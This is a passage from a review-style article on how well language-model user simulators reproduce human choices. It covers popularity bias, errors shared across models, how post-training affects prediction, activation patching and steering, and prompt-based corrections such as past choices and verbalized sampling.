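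|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Agent4Rec | 1.00 → 3.10 | 3.18 → 7.44 |
| Half | SimUSER | 4.44 → 4.97 | 4.85 → 7.12 |
| One in ten | Agent4Rec | 1.00 → 3.89 | 3.06 → 6.51 |
| One in ten | SimUSER | 2.02 → 4.99 | 3.89 → 6.03 |

Making Agent4Rec's simulated users more active was meant to make them browse more, but it also made them more satisfied. Active users were twice as satisfied with a list of mostly unsuitable films as inactive users were with a much better list. A developer who used these scores to compare recommenders would mostly be measuring how active the simulated users were. Changing how varied a user's tastes were, or how closely the user followed other people's ratings, moved satisfaction by less than 1 point.

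Active users also chose items that were less similar to their personas, even on the same page. In the one-in-ten condition, they accepted about 42 percent of the films they saw, or roughly six films over nearly four pages, though only two films on the whole list suited them. This is a clear case of misuse, because the prompt's statement about activity affected the wrong thing.

Kim and colleagues argue that real active users are stricter, because people who rate more films give lower ratings on average (a rank correlation of −0.37, but only −0.07 for CDs). The lower ratings could also be explained by people who watch a great many films running out of favourites and trying less suitable ones. If so, simulated active users would be realistic in accepting unsuitable films, but not in enjoying them.

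The remedy gives each simulated user a standard for judging pages, called a page-level quality anchor. Software counts how many of the user's five favourite categories each item in past sessions belonged to, then averages these counts, giving recent sessions more weight. It calculates the same kind of average for the current page and divides it by the anchor. If a user's past films averaged 1.5 favourite genres each and the four films on a page average 0.75, the ratio is 0.5. A film page with a ratio under 0.7 counts as below standard. After two such pages in a row, the user has to leave, however active they are. A good page keeps even an inactive user browsing for one more page.

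With the anchor, active users browsed fewer unsuitable pages and their satisfaction rose less, but the exit rule nearly guarantees this. A better test used the simulated choices to train a recommender and checked its predictions against real users' choices. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the anchor raised the result for inactive Agent4Rec users from 0.282 to 0.305 with films and from 0.332 to 0.348 with CDs. For active users, whose behaviour had prompted the anchor, the film score rose only from 0.2945 to 0.2950. In this test, the anchor may have helped mainly by stopping inactive users from leaving too early. GPT-4o also rated the anchored behaviour as more human, but this is weak evidence because a model's rating is not a record of what people do.

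### Famous airports and best-selling mixers

A simulated user shows popularity bias when it chooses well-known items over ones that better suit the person it simulates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) examined how nine open models spread their choices over 300 American airports, 300 restaurants in Indianapolis and 300 home and kitchen products. The prompt gave a person's age and education, listed all the options, and asked for a probability for each.

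The simulated customers favoured famous options. Large hub airports were the top destinations from most starting points, national chains such as Starbucks, Chipotle and Subway ranked highest among restaurants, and a KitchenAid mixer was among the top products. The ten highest-ranked options received 75 percent of the probability for flights from Indianapolis, 79 percent for products and 49 percent for restaurants.

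These figures do not establish a bias, because many real travellers also fly to hubs, and Huang and colleagues had no human choices to compare the figures with. Their pilot test does show how much variety a model can lose when it makes one choice at a time. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote out probabilities for trips from Indianapolis, it included about 35 destinations. When it named one destination per run, it chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 runs. At a temperature of 1, it chose O'Hare in 97 percent of runs and Chicago's other airport in the rest.

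The models also differed in which famous places they favoured. For the same traveller, two Llama models of different sizes had the same most likely destination only 5 to 30 percent of the time. Changing the model generally altered the probabilities more than changing the traveller's age or education, although switching between the two largest Llama models had about the same effect as changing the traveller's age.

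Testing for popularity bias requires options that are equally popular. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran such a test with Amazon beauty products. Simulated users saw a list of products and had to pick out the ones a real customer had chosen. In one version the other products were random. In another they were as popular and as highly rated as the real choices, so popularity no longer helped to identify the right answers. Simulators given only a list of past purchases and ratings, or a basic profile, were among those most affected by popularity. Those given profiles written to summarise the customer's tastes were less affected.

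### Errors that different models share

Averaging several models could cancel out their mistakes if each model made different ones. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested this with survey answers rather than logs. Six models from four families answered 60 opinion questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the share of simulated people who chose each answer with the share of real people who did.

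Errors common to all six models made up 58 percent of the variance in their errors, so averaging the six would reduce the typical error by only about a quarter. Adding more models of the same kind would help little, because averaging six already removes five-sixths of the variance from their separate errors. Removing the rest would bring the total reduction to roughly 30 percent.

About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country. If all the models overestimate support for a policy by 15 points everywhere, their estimate of the difference between France and Japan can still be right. To check that this constant error was real, Zerhoudi measured it in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting errors measured on unrelated questions made the estimates worse.

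So agreement between models is a poor sign that they are right, though disagreement is a more useful warning that they may be wrong, particularly about differences between countries. But after Zerhoudi set aside the one-fifth of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most, 55 percent of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict were still off by more than 10 points.

Models also share errors when simulating choices where people had something to lose. In a smaller test, Zerhoudi compared simulations with records of whether people had agreed to donate to charity after a persuasive conversation, and every model overstated people's engagement. In the sales simulations, Claude and DeepSeek made customers too eager by similar amounts. Averaging models might therefore even out their separate preferences for particular airports, but it would not remove the excess eagerness they all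 give to customers.

The errors the models share suggest common causes, such as overlapping training text or similar post-training. The errors could also come from the test itself, since all six models received the same kind of prompt, and survey respondents may answer an interviewer differently than they would in private. Because all six models are post-trained assistants, comparing them cannot separate the effects of the training text from those of post-training.

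## Comparisons of training stages and studies of model internals

If the pretraining text were the only reason models favour generic factors, a base model should favour them as strongly as the assistant built from it. Companies rarely release the base versions of their leading models, so researchers have to make this comparison with open models, many of them small.

### Predicting 26 million responses

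Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It holds about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, who chose between gambles, judged moral dilemmas, played economic games or learned by trial and error. Each transcript records one participant's whole session. The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to each response the participant actually made, and averaged the results as a negative log-likelihood:

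NLL = −(1/N) × Σ*ᵢ* ln p*ᵢ*

Here p*ᵢ* is the probability the model gave to response *i*, and N is the number of responses. Lower scores are better. A response adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gave it 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

In the worked example, 62 of the 100 travellers drive. A simulator that gives the car a probability of 0.62 for every traveller has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.66, and one that gives it 0.95 has an average of 1.17. If each had to pick the more likely option, both would pick the car every time and match 62 travellers. Their match rates would therefore be equal, and only the negative log-likelihood would reflect the second simulator's overconfidence.

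Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people less accurately than their own base models in almost every comparison within the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They measured the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It averaged 0.11 for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and 0.14 for reasoning training. Both are below 0.2, which psychologists usually call a small effect. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

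Overconfidence alone could produce such a gap, as it does for the travellers. But it should not affect accuracy, because sharpening a model's probabilities does not change which response is most likely. The post-trained models were also less accurate in the experiments with a fixed set of choices, so post-training must have changed which response they favoured, at least sometimes. Typicality bias cannot do that when the possible responses are equally good, but training for correct answers can, and some of the largest gaps were in experiments on reasoning.

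Binz and colleagues also put personal information before each transcript, as interview questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This had almost no effect on prediction for either base or instruction-tuned models (d from −0.02 to 0.02), and the effect was still negligible in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

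If post-training were the only cause, the base models would be expected to benefit from personal information, but none did noticeably. The result doesn't show whether the models failed to use something valuable. Knowing someone's nationality may reveal little about how they learn which of two slot machines pays more. The transcript also included all the participant's earlier responses in the session, and after 50 of those, age or education may add little.

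### Where post-training helps

Post-training makes models worse at some kinds of prediction, but not all. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller again. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22. Giving both models an identical prompt reduced the ratio from almost 10 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so prompt format explains some of the base models' advantage, but not most of it.

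In single-round games, the post-trained models were the better predictors of people's choices about four times as often as the base models were, and in choices between lotteries about twice as often. They also predicted better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pulls predictions towards what people ought to do, which makes them more accurate when people roughly behave that way. In the single-round games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the textbook solution, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to that solution than the base models' were.

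The lottery result seems to contradict Psych-201, where post-training worsened predictions in every domain, including risky choice. Differences in scoring may explain much of the discrepancy. Overly extreme probabilities barely lower a correlation, and the single-round and lottery tests compared predictions with the share of people who chose each option rather than with individual choices.

The reversal after the first round may be the most interesting result for simulating individuals, because from then on the prompt records what this player and the opponent have done. The comparison fits two explanations. Post-training may weaken a model's use of that record, or people in general may stop following textbook strategy once somebody has cheated them. In the second case, a base model could predict choices better without distinguishing one player from another.

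### Describing a spread of answers without producing it

A model that keeps giving the same answer may still hold accurate information about how answers vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, giving one answer per run. In 200 runs at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The instruction evidently affected which answer the model favoured, but not how often it gave that answer.

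They then asked for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities themselves, in a single reply. On five tasks of this kind, at most 5 percent of the answers would have had to change for the result to match the target. (This share is called the total variation distance, and it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.)

The output probabilities show how extreme the collapse is. For a 70/30 split, the logarithms of the two probabilities should differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. In GPT-4o they differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Temperature divides this difference, so restoring the right split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows no more than 2. Without the instruction about percentages the difference was 6.5, so asking for variety had made the model more certain. The difference was smaller for some other targets,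 but still far too large.

To find out where this comes from, Jang and colleagues gave similar tasks to open models before and after instruction tuning.

| Average distance from the target distribution | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were also unreliable, and all three missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin. Instruction tuning made this weakness worse. In OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The rise before preference training is further evidence of a cause other than typicality bias.

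Two controls strengthen the case against instruction tuning. A version of Qwen2.5 given much more training on code and other text, instead of instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20, so more training is not harmful in itself. The researchers also subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added varying amounts of the difference back to the base model, keeping the prompt unchanged. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125 percent.

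GPT-4o answered real survey questions as personas with six demographic facts each. For 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 runs. The pooled answers of 100 personas were 0.46 away from the public's answers. When GPT-4o was asked in a single request to describe the public's answers, its description was within 0.22 of them.

Both figures measure aggregate fidelity, not individual fidelity. The study explains well why one persona gets the same answer on every run, but not why different personas get similar answers.

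### How training changes the effect of a personal detail

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, looked at that directly. They changed one detail of a persona at a time, such as age or tolerance of risk, and measured how far the log odds of answer A over answer B moved:

effect = ln[P(A) / P(B)] with one value of the detail − ln[P(A) / P(B)] with another

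In the worked example, a liking for reading on trains raises the log odds of taking the train from −0.5 to 1.0, an effect of 1.5. The researchers measured such effects for 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training. If post-training only doubled a model's sensitivity to personas, every attribute's effect would double, and the effect of reading would become 3.

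In OLMo-3, training on example responses strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. In three series of models, the effects after each training stage were estimated by multiplying all the effects before it by the same number. For the example-response stage, this left 63 to 97 percent of the error that came from assuming no change, compared with 22 to 31 percent for the preference stage that followed. Apparently, training on examples changes which details matter, while preference training mostly changes how much they all matter. Small changes are easier to approximate with one multiplier, but the contrast remained in OLMo-3, where the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

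Zhou and colleagues compared versions of eight models on American survey questions. For every model, the version that reacted most to personas was a post-trained one, but for six of the eight, another version fitted the human answers better. Using human answers to choose one temperature per model removed nearly all of this disadvantage. For surveys, post-training therefore seems to do harm mainly by making models overconfident, whereas in Psych-201 it also changed which response they favoured.

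Changing the sampling temperature could not correct mistakes about which of two groups was more likely to give an answer. The post-trained models identified the right group in 57 to 70 percent of cases, and base models did so in 54 to 70 percent. Guessing would be right in 50 percent of cases, and two halves of the human sample agreed in 95 percent. Post-training changed the result significantly only in Llama 3.1, where it improved accuracy. Most errors about the direction of group differences were therefore present before post-training.

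Base models also made little use of a detail when it was one of many. When the researchers inserted a statement about one trait into a full profile, it had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had alone. At that rate, the sentence about reading would raise the chance of taking the train from 0.38 to 0.41 at most, instead of 0.73. Some loss is reasonable, because the rest of a profile may already hint at the trait, and the statement's position or the length of the prompt may contribute. The remaining effects were also small enough for rounding in the computation to matter. Still, these models had no post-training, so a loss this large suggests that pre-training can leave a model unable to make full use of a stated preference. If assistants share this weakness, that would help explain why hundreds of recorded answers added so little to the digital twins in the Columbia mega-study.

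### Following a persona through the model

Comparing outputs shows that a detail affected the answer, but not how. When a model processes a prompt, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. Researchers can copy activations from one run to another, or change them, to see how this affects the answer.

Activation patching copies a model's internal activations from one run into another. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave a small Llama model exam questions to answer as, for example, "an Asian student" or "a good student". They picked questions that the model got right under one description and wrong under another, then copied the activations of one component at a time from the right run into the wrong one. The components that mattered most were early layers,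 which added information to the representation of the word describing the student, and attention layers in the middle of the model, which passed that information on towards the answer. Patching that one word in the first layer had almost the same effect as patching the whole prompt there.

This identifies a route through which a persona can influence an answer, but flattering and unflattering descriptions changed the probability of a correct answer by only about 0.003 on average. The personas were one word long, and the study did not test preferences because it used exam questions, which have right answers.

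Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied how a persona combines with a task. Xu used four prompts (with both, with either one, and with neither) to measure how much the persona and the task each shifted the activations, then added the two shifts. Replacing the real activations at the end of the prompt with this sum, in an early or middle layer, hardly changed the next few words the model produced. If persona and task simply added up throughout a model, a persona would shift the activations in the same direction for every task. It could not produce the reactions to particular questions that make up most of the stable difference between people.

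The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the persona was still in the prompt, where later layers could read it again. When Xu subtracted the persona's contribution at the same point, words typical of the persona still appeared in 15 of 24 answers, compared with 16 when nothing was altered and 14 with the sum. Deleting the persona from the prompt cut the number to 1. Inserting the stored activations into a prompt without the persona recovered little of its effect. A model apparently keeps using the persona's text as it writes, so a single set of numbers can't replace the description.

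### A direction for "user"

Simulated customers are too polite and too slow to give up, perhaps because the model reverts to its role as an assistant. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this role in the model's activations. They had the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model reflect on hundreds of real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the user-role vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, a method called steering, pushes the model towards the user's role.

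Steering made messages shorter and more casual. In a test against real students' conversations with an AI tutor, another model rated similarity on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering raised the score for writing style from 2.10 to 2.33, but the score for how the students interacted with the tutor stayed at 3.13.

| Share of student messages containing | Real students | Simulated, no steering | Simulated, strong steering |
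|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering corrected the shortage of misunderstandings, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes and did not reduce the excess of questions. In a separate test, strong steering made the model predict more often that a user would abandon a conversation, but the model predicted the right moment in less than 6 percent of cases. Similarly, the simulated parents could act uninterested, but not at the right times.

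Strong steering also made the output less similar to the individual student described in the prompt. When the prompt described the student's writing style, overall similarity fell from 3.49 to 3.20. When it described how the student interacted, a little steering helped slightly, but strong steering lowered the score from 3.19 to 2.97. Jeong and colleagues also had a model rank four versions of each conversation by how clearly they expressed a feature of the student's profile. The most strongly steered version ranked last in 38 to 39 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

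This is unsurprising, because the vector is an average over hundreds of conversations, which keeps what users have in common and removes what sets them apart. Adding it to every simulation replaces one generic factor, the typical assistant, with another, the typical user. Describing the student in the prompt improved realism far more, raising the overall score from 2.57 to 3.43 without steering.

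### From a cue to a choice

Researchers have come closer to tracing how cues about a user's group change a model's activations and, in turn, its recommendations. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had five models recommend films after conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age, and after matching conversations without the hints. In the conditions where recommendations clearly changed, they usually changed more when the hint had altered the activations more, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the hint's direction from the activations could suppress the change in recommendations, though not in every model or for every characteristic. When a conversation hinted at two characteristics, the changes in activations roughly added up, but the recommendations changed 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the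 separate shifts, possibly because a list of five films has too little room to reflect both. However, the models were recommending films to users rather than simulating users' choices.

The closest work on individuals is *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models a user's past writing or ratings, switched off one attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) at a time, and measured how much less probable the user's real output became. The heads that mattered most differed greatly from user to user, which could mean that models handle different people's tastes through different heads. But the differences could also arise because users write about different subjects, or because rankings based on a few examples vary by chance. The researchers did not repeat the measurement without that history, so some of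 these heads may help with rating products for any user.

None of these studies traces a specific person's preference through a model to a simulated choice, but activation patching could. A researcher would need a traveller whose real choices are on record, and two personas for that traveller that differ only in a sentence saying whether they like reading on trains. The researcher would run the model on both personas and copy the activations for that sentence from one run to the other, one layer at a time. This would show whether the preference fades before the model produces its answer, or whether the model still uses it but gives it the wrong weight.

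## Corrections that change what the model is told

The easiest way to correct a simulation is to change its prompt, which requires no access to the model's weights. A better prompt can supply a missing preference or leave out details that the model misuses. It is less certain that a prompt can make a model use a preference the persona already contains.

### Past choices in place of demographics

Past choices reflect how much weight a person gives each attribute, even if the person could not explain those weights. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 561 people in the UK chose between heating systems, energy-saving renovations, and ways of owning and controlling the equipment. Each person made six choices on each subject, each time from three options, and four models predicted the sixth choice.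 Depending on the version, the prompt included the person's first five choices, demographic facts, or statements about values and attitudes, many of them environmental.

| Personal information in the prompt | GPT-3.5, correct | DeepSeek-R1, correct | DeepSeek-R1, error in overall shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 47% | 275 |
| Demographics | 39% | 47% | 213 |
| Attitudes | 32% | 43% | 217 |
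| Five past choices | 50% | 77% | 15 |
| All three | 47% | 72% | 21 |

(The last column is a chi-square statistic. It grows as the simulated shares of the three options move away from the real ones, and chance alone would rarely take it above 6.)

Adding five past choices to the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 30 points, while adding demographics didn't raise it. A mixed logit model, which economists use when people weigh attributes differently, was right 60 percent of the time. The demographic prompts therefore failed mainly because they lacked information, much of which the five choices supplied.

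All four models were less accurate when given the attitudes than when given no personal information, which suggests that they misused the attitudes. The models already chose gas boilers and unrenovated homes too rarely, and a statement about caring for the environment sounds relevant to both. Adding the attitudes also moved the overall shares further from the real ones in three of the four models.

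Adding other information could cancel the benefit of giving a model past choices. Llama 3.1 was right 42 percent of the time with no personal information, 48 percent with past choices and 38 percent with all the information. When the researchers asked the three weaker models which information they had ignored, the models most often named the past choices. Models' accounts of their own decisions are unreliable, but this answer is consistent with the drop in accuracy.

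Part of the 30-point gain came from predicting the group's overall choices better, not individual preferences. Giving DeepSeek-R1 people's past choices nearly removed its general bias against the less green options, and that alone would produce more matches. Some people probably also chose the same kind of option every time. A rule that repeated each person's usual choice might therefore have done well, but the study compared the models only with random guessing and the mixed logit model.

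*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports both of the missing comparisons. Thirty-two trained annotators judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful, with "neutral" as a third answer. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task. The researchers put up to eight of these judgments in a prompt and had a model predict 60 others by the same person. The annotators also watched replays of their own sessions and explained their reasoning aloud, and some prompts included those explanations.

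Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 58.1 percent on harmfulness and from 50.0 to 55.8 percent on helpfulness when it was given eight judgments and their explanations, the setting that He and colleagues recommend. Across all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, the average gains were 2.8 points on harmfulness and 1.4 points on helpfulness.

Replacing each annotator's examples with examples from other annotators lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmfulness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models did learn something about the particular person. But their predictions were not significantly better than always guessing that person's most frequent answer.

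The annotator disagreed with the majority on about a fifth of the pairs. The models predicted these answers correctly 37 percent of the time on harmfulness and 36 percent on helpfulness. He and colleagues regard this as evidence of individual simulation, because a prediction based on the majority would always be wrong on these pairs. But a random choice among three answers would be right 33 percent of the time, so the comparison with other people's examples is much better evidence. Accuracy was also lower for annotators who often disagreed with the others, the people for whom an individual simulation would be most useful.

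The spoken explanations raised accuracy by 1.6 and 3.6 points over judgments alone. Logs of what the annotators clicked and how long they looked at it reduced accuracy. Evidently, the models could apply the stated reasons to new cases, while the logs mostly added noise.

A long record of past choices takes up a lot of space in a prompt. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) condensed people's answers about privacy into short descriptions. A model wrote five descriptions of each person, and another model used each one to predict the answers it was based on. The best description then went through up to three rounds of correction. On new questions from the same five surveys, the descriptions worked about as well as the full records with 80 to 95 percent less text, and predictions based on them were 6 to 17 points more accurate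 than those of a model with no personal information. The descriptions also reproduced the overall distribution of answers slightly better than the full records.

The study did not compare its accuracy for individuals with that of always predicting the most common human answer, which can be very accurate on such questions. In one example, predictions based on the descriptions matched 50 of 54 people's views on sharing thermostat data with an entertainment app, but 47 of the 54 had called it unacceptable, so predicting that answer for everyone would have produced only three more errors.

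### Reasons invented by the model

Spoken explanations are expensive to collect, so Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, had a model invent them. The model wrote a plausible reason for each of eight answers a person had already given. The researchers added these reasons to the persona and asked new questions. In some versions, the reasons had to follow a psychological theory, which the researchers call a scaffold. One scaffold concerns people's basic beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or interesting.

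| What GPT-4 knew about the person | Survey answers, correct | Film ratings, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 45.7% | 35.3% |
| Demographics and eight past answers | 49.6% | 34.8% |
| The same, with invented reasons | 53.7% | 24.8% |
| The same, with reasons based on beliefs about the world | 54.4% | 38.0% |
| The same, with reasons based on a theory of values | 53.5% | 39.9% |

An invented reason cannot supply a missing preference, because the model writes it from facts already in the prompt. If the method improves individual predictions, it must be by helping the model use those facts. On survey questions, most of the gain came from reasons not based on any theory. On film ratings, reasons of that kind lowered accuracy by 10 points, and only theory-based reasons helped.

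In a smaller test, 100 people wrote reasons for nine of their own answers. GPT-4 then correctly predicted 39.4 percent of their other answers with no reasons, 46.7 percent with reasons invented from beliefs about the world, and 48.5 percent with the people's own reasons. The invented reasons produced about four-fifths of the improvement that people's own reasons did, even though the invented ones may have been wrong.

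The model may have guessed people's reasons well, or any text written in character may help. Without a persona, GPT-4 often refused to give an opinion because it was an AI, and more text about the person may have reduced such refusals. That would raise accuracy without improving the simulation of any individual. Joshi and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of the reasons and accuracy, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. They did not compare the results with the most common answer, so the absolute accuracy is hard to judge.

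Invented details can also make simulated people more alike. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built personas from the records of 2,414 people in the World Values Survey in Turkey. Adding a model-written backstory lowered agreement with the real distribution of answers by 10 to 11 points out of 100 and made the answers less varied. A model that has to explain why someone took the train will probably mention the fare or the environment. That generic factor then appears in the next prompt as a fact about the person.

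### Choosing which facts to include

If some details distort a prediction, leaving them out may improve it. In *PERSONAFACTOR*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to select what matters for each request. They had a model explain why particular replies suited particular users in about 66,000 recorded interactions, then grouped the explanations into 13 factors, including whether a reply respects the user's practical constraints and whether it matches the user's style. The factors are the same for everyone, and the user's history shows how each one applies.

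To select factors, the model first drafts a reply with all 13 in the prompt. The software then removes one factor at a time and measures how much less probable the same draft becomes:

influence of factor *f* = ln P(draft | all factors) − ln P(draft | all factors except *f*)

It makes the same calculation for the model's judgment of which factors are relevant, combines the two scores and keeps the strongest factors. The model then writes its final reply using only those factors.

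Su and colleagues had a small Qwen model answer personal questions and another model score the replies. The replies scored 0.442 when the first model was given selected factors, 0.433 when it was given all 13, and 0.416 when it was given only the user's history. With the same number of factors chosen at random, the replies scored 0.008 to 0.017 below the full method, depending on the subject. The selection therefore helped a little, but the test measured the quality of written replies, not how well the model predicted people's choices.

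Using this method to simulate choices could also preserve the model's mistakes, because the influence score measures how much the model uses a factor, not how well the factor predicts people's choices. If a model relies on a traveller's concern for the environment and ignores her reading, selecting facts by their scores will keep the concern and drop the reading, even if the reading matters more to her choice. Selecting facts by how well they predict choices requires answers from real people.

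*What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated clicks on an advert for a jelly product with real ones. Google had shown the advert 974,423 times to five groups, defined by age, sex, parenthood and income, and people clicked 3,578 times. Given only the demographics, GPT-5 nano predicted 947,516 clicks. Other researchers also found that simulations overestimated people's eagerness on the Chinese video app.

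The researchers then changed the prompt. The table shows the average error in daily clicks per group, where the real average was about 102.

| Prompt or rule | Average error |
|---|---|
| Basic persona and time of day, with a warning that most people ignore adverts | 153.5 |
| Detailed persona, with a typical click rate of 0.5% | 109.9 |
| No model, click rate of 0.2% for everyone | 51.1 |
| Detailed persona, told that younger adults ignore adverts more | 37.7 |
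| Basic persona, told that younger adults ignore adverts more | 24.9 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that relative statements work better than numbers, and that a short persona works better than a detailed one. But the statement about age describes the main pattern in their data. The two oldest groups clicked on more than 0.6 percent of adverts, and the three younger groups on less than 0.3 percent. A company with a new product would not know in advance whether its customers followed this pattern. The researchers also compared the prompts on the same week of data they used to report the results. A small change in the wording of the statement raised the error from 24.9 to 35.2.

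The detailed personas added personality and occupation, which Google does not offer as ways to target adverts, so the campaign data gave no basis for choosing those details. The result therefore shows that adding unsupported details makes predictions worse, not that knowing more about real customers would. The improvement was only in predicting click rates for five groups, since the study never predicted an individual's click.

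### Searching a customer's own posts

A customer's reviews are closer to an individual record. Xuan and colleagues built twins from Reddit posts and used retrieval to put only the relevant posts into the prompt. Software converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a twin chooses between two monitors, the software finds the user's posts closest in meaning to the monitors' features. If it finds nothing relevant, it supplies several recent posts instead.

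Retrieval mainly helps when the model lacks information about the user's preferences, and it works best when the user has written about the feature in question. Xuan and colleagues report that twins without retrieval gave similar answers whoever they represented, while twins with retrieval differed from one another. They give no figures for this comparison, and the differences between twins may not match those between the people they copy. The accuracy test doesn't settle this because it compared the twins only with random guessing.

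The pooled conjoint results are even less informative about individuals. The weight for an ultrawide screen was 0.03, close to zero. Either the twins were indifferent to the shape of the screen, or about half wanted an ultrawide one and half did not. A manufacturer would want to offer both shapes only in the second case.

Retrieval may also repeat the error of relying on whatever sounds relevant. A search for posts about trains and cars would find a traveller's complaints about fares. It could easily miss a post about finishing three novels a month on the way to work, which would better predict the traveller's choice.

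### Asking for the whole distribution

Other prompts are meant to correct the spread of answers. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the theory of typicality bias, also proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each. Software then draws one joke according to those probabilities. For the traveller, the prompt would request the probability of each mode of transport. If the model writes 0.62 for the car and 0.38 for the train, the software draws "car" in about 62 of 100 runs.

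After post-training, the model may still favour one reply, but with this method that reply contains several options. Software then makes the random draw, which it does much better than the model. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution it could not sample from, and *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites similar results from other studies, including one on rock-paper-scissors.

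The variety may come from asking for many answers at once, with or without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for many answers at once without probabilities. With 100 answers to questions that have many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 87 percent of the possibilities with probabilities and 93 percent without. For a small Llama model, the figures were 94 and 92 percent. A simulation still needs the probabilities, because a list of options does not show how many people would choose each one. But the probabilities may be poor. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that language models are reluctant to express uncertainty and poorly calibrated when they use numbers.

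Özkan compared this approach with simulating people one at a time. In four scenarios, a Qwen model gave a distribution for the whole population and also answered separately as each of 40 people from the Turkish survey. Özkan repeated each scenario five times, which gave 20 units. The most common option received an average of 36 percent in the direct distribution and 69 percent among the simulated individuals. Özkan counted a unit as collapsed if the most common option's share was more than 15 points higher among the simulated individuals than in the direct distribution, and 85 percent of units met this criterion.

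The 85 percent compares two sets of answers from the model, so it does not measure distance from real people. When Özkan compared three models' direct distributions with real survey answers, the direct distributions had standard deviations 1.26 to 1.37 times the human figure, while ordinary simulations had 0.40 to 0.56 times. Some of the apparent collapse may therefore reflect too much variety in the direct distributions. They still matched the human distributions better overall than the simulations did, with agreement 7 to 10 points higher out of 100.

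This gain applies only to the overall share. If software randomly assigns the correct number of car trips among the 100 travellers, the share is exactly right, but only about 53 of them are assigned the choice they would really make.

Özkan's proposal adds a step that assigns answers to the personas. The software multiplies an option's share in the population by a score for how well it fits each persona, so a persona suited to train travel is more likely to receive one of the train trips. If the score depends on age and income, the trips will go to personas of the right age and income, whether or not they like reading on trains. Özkan does not claim to simulate particular individuals.

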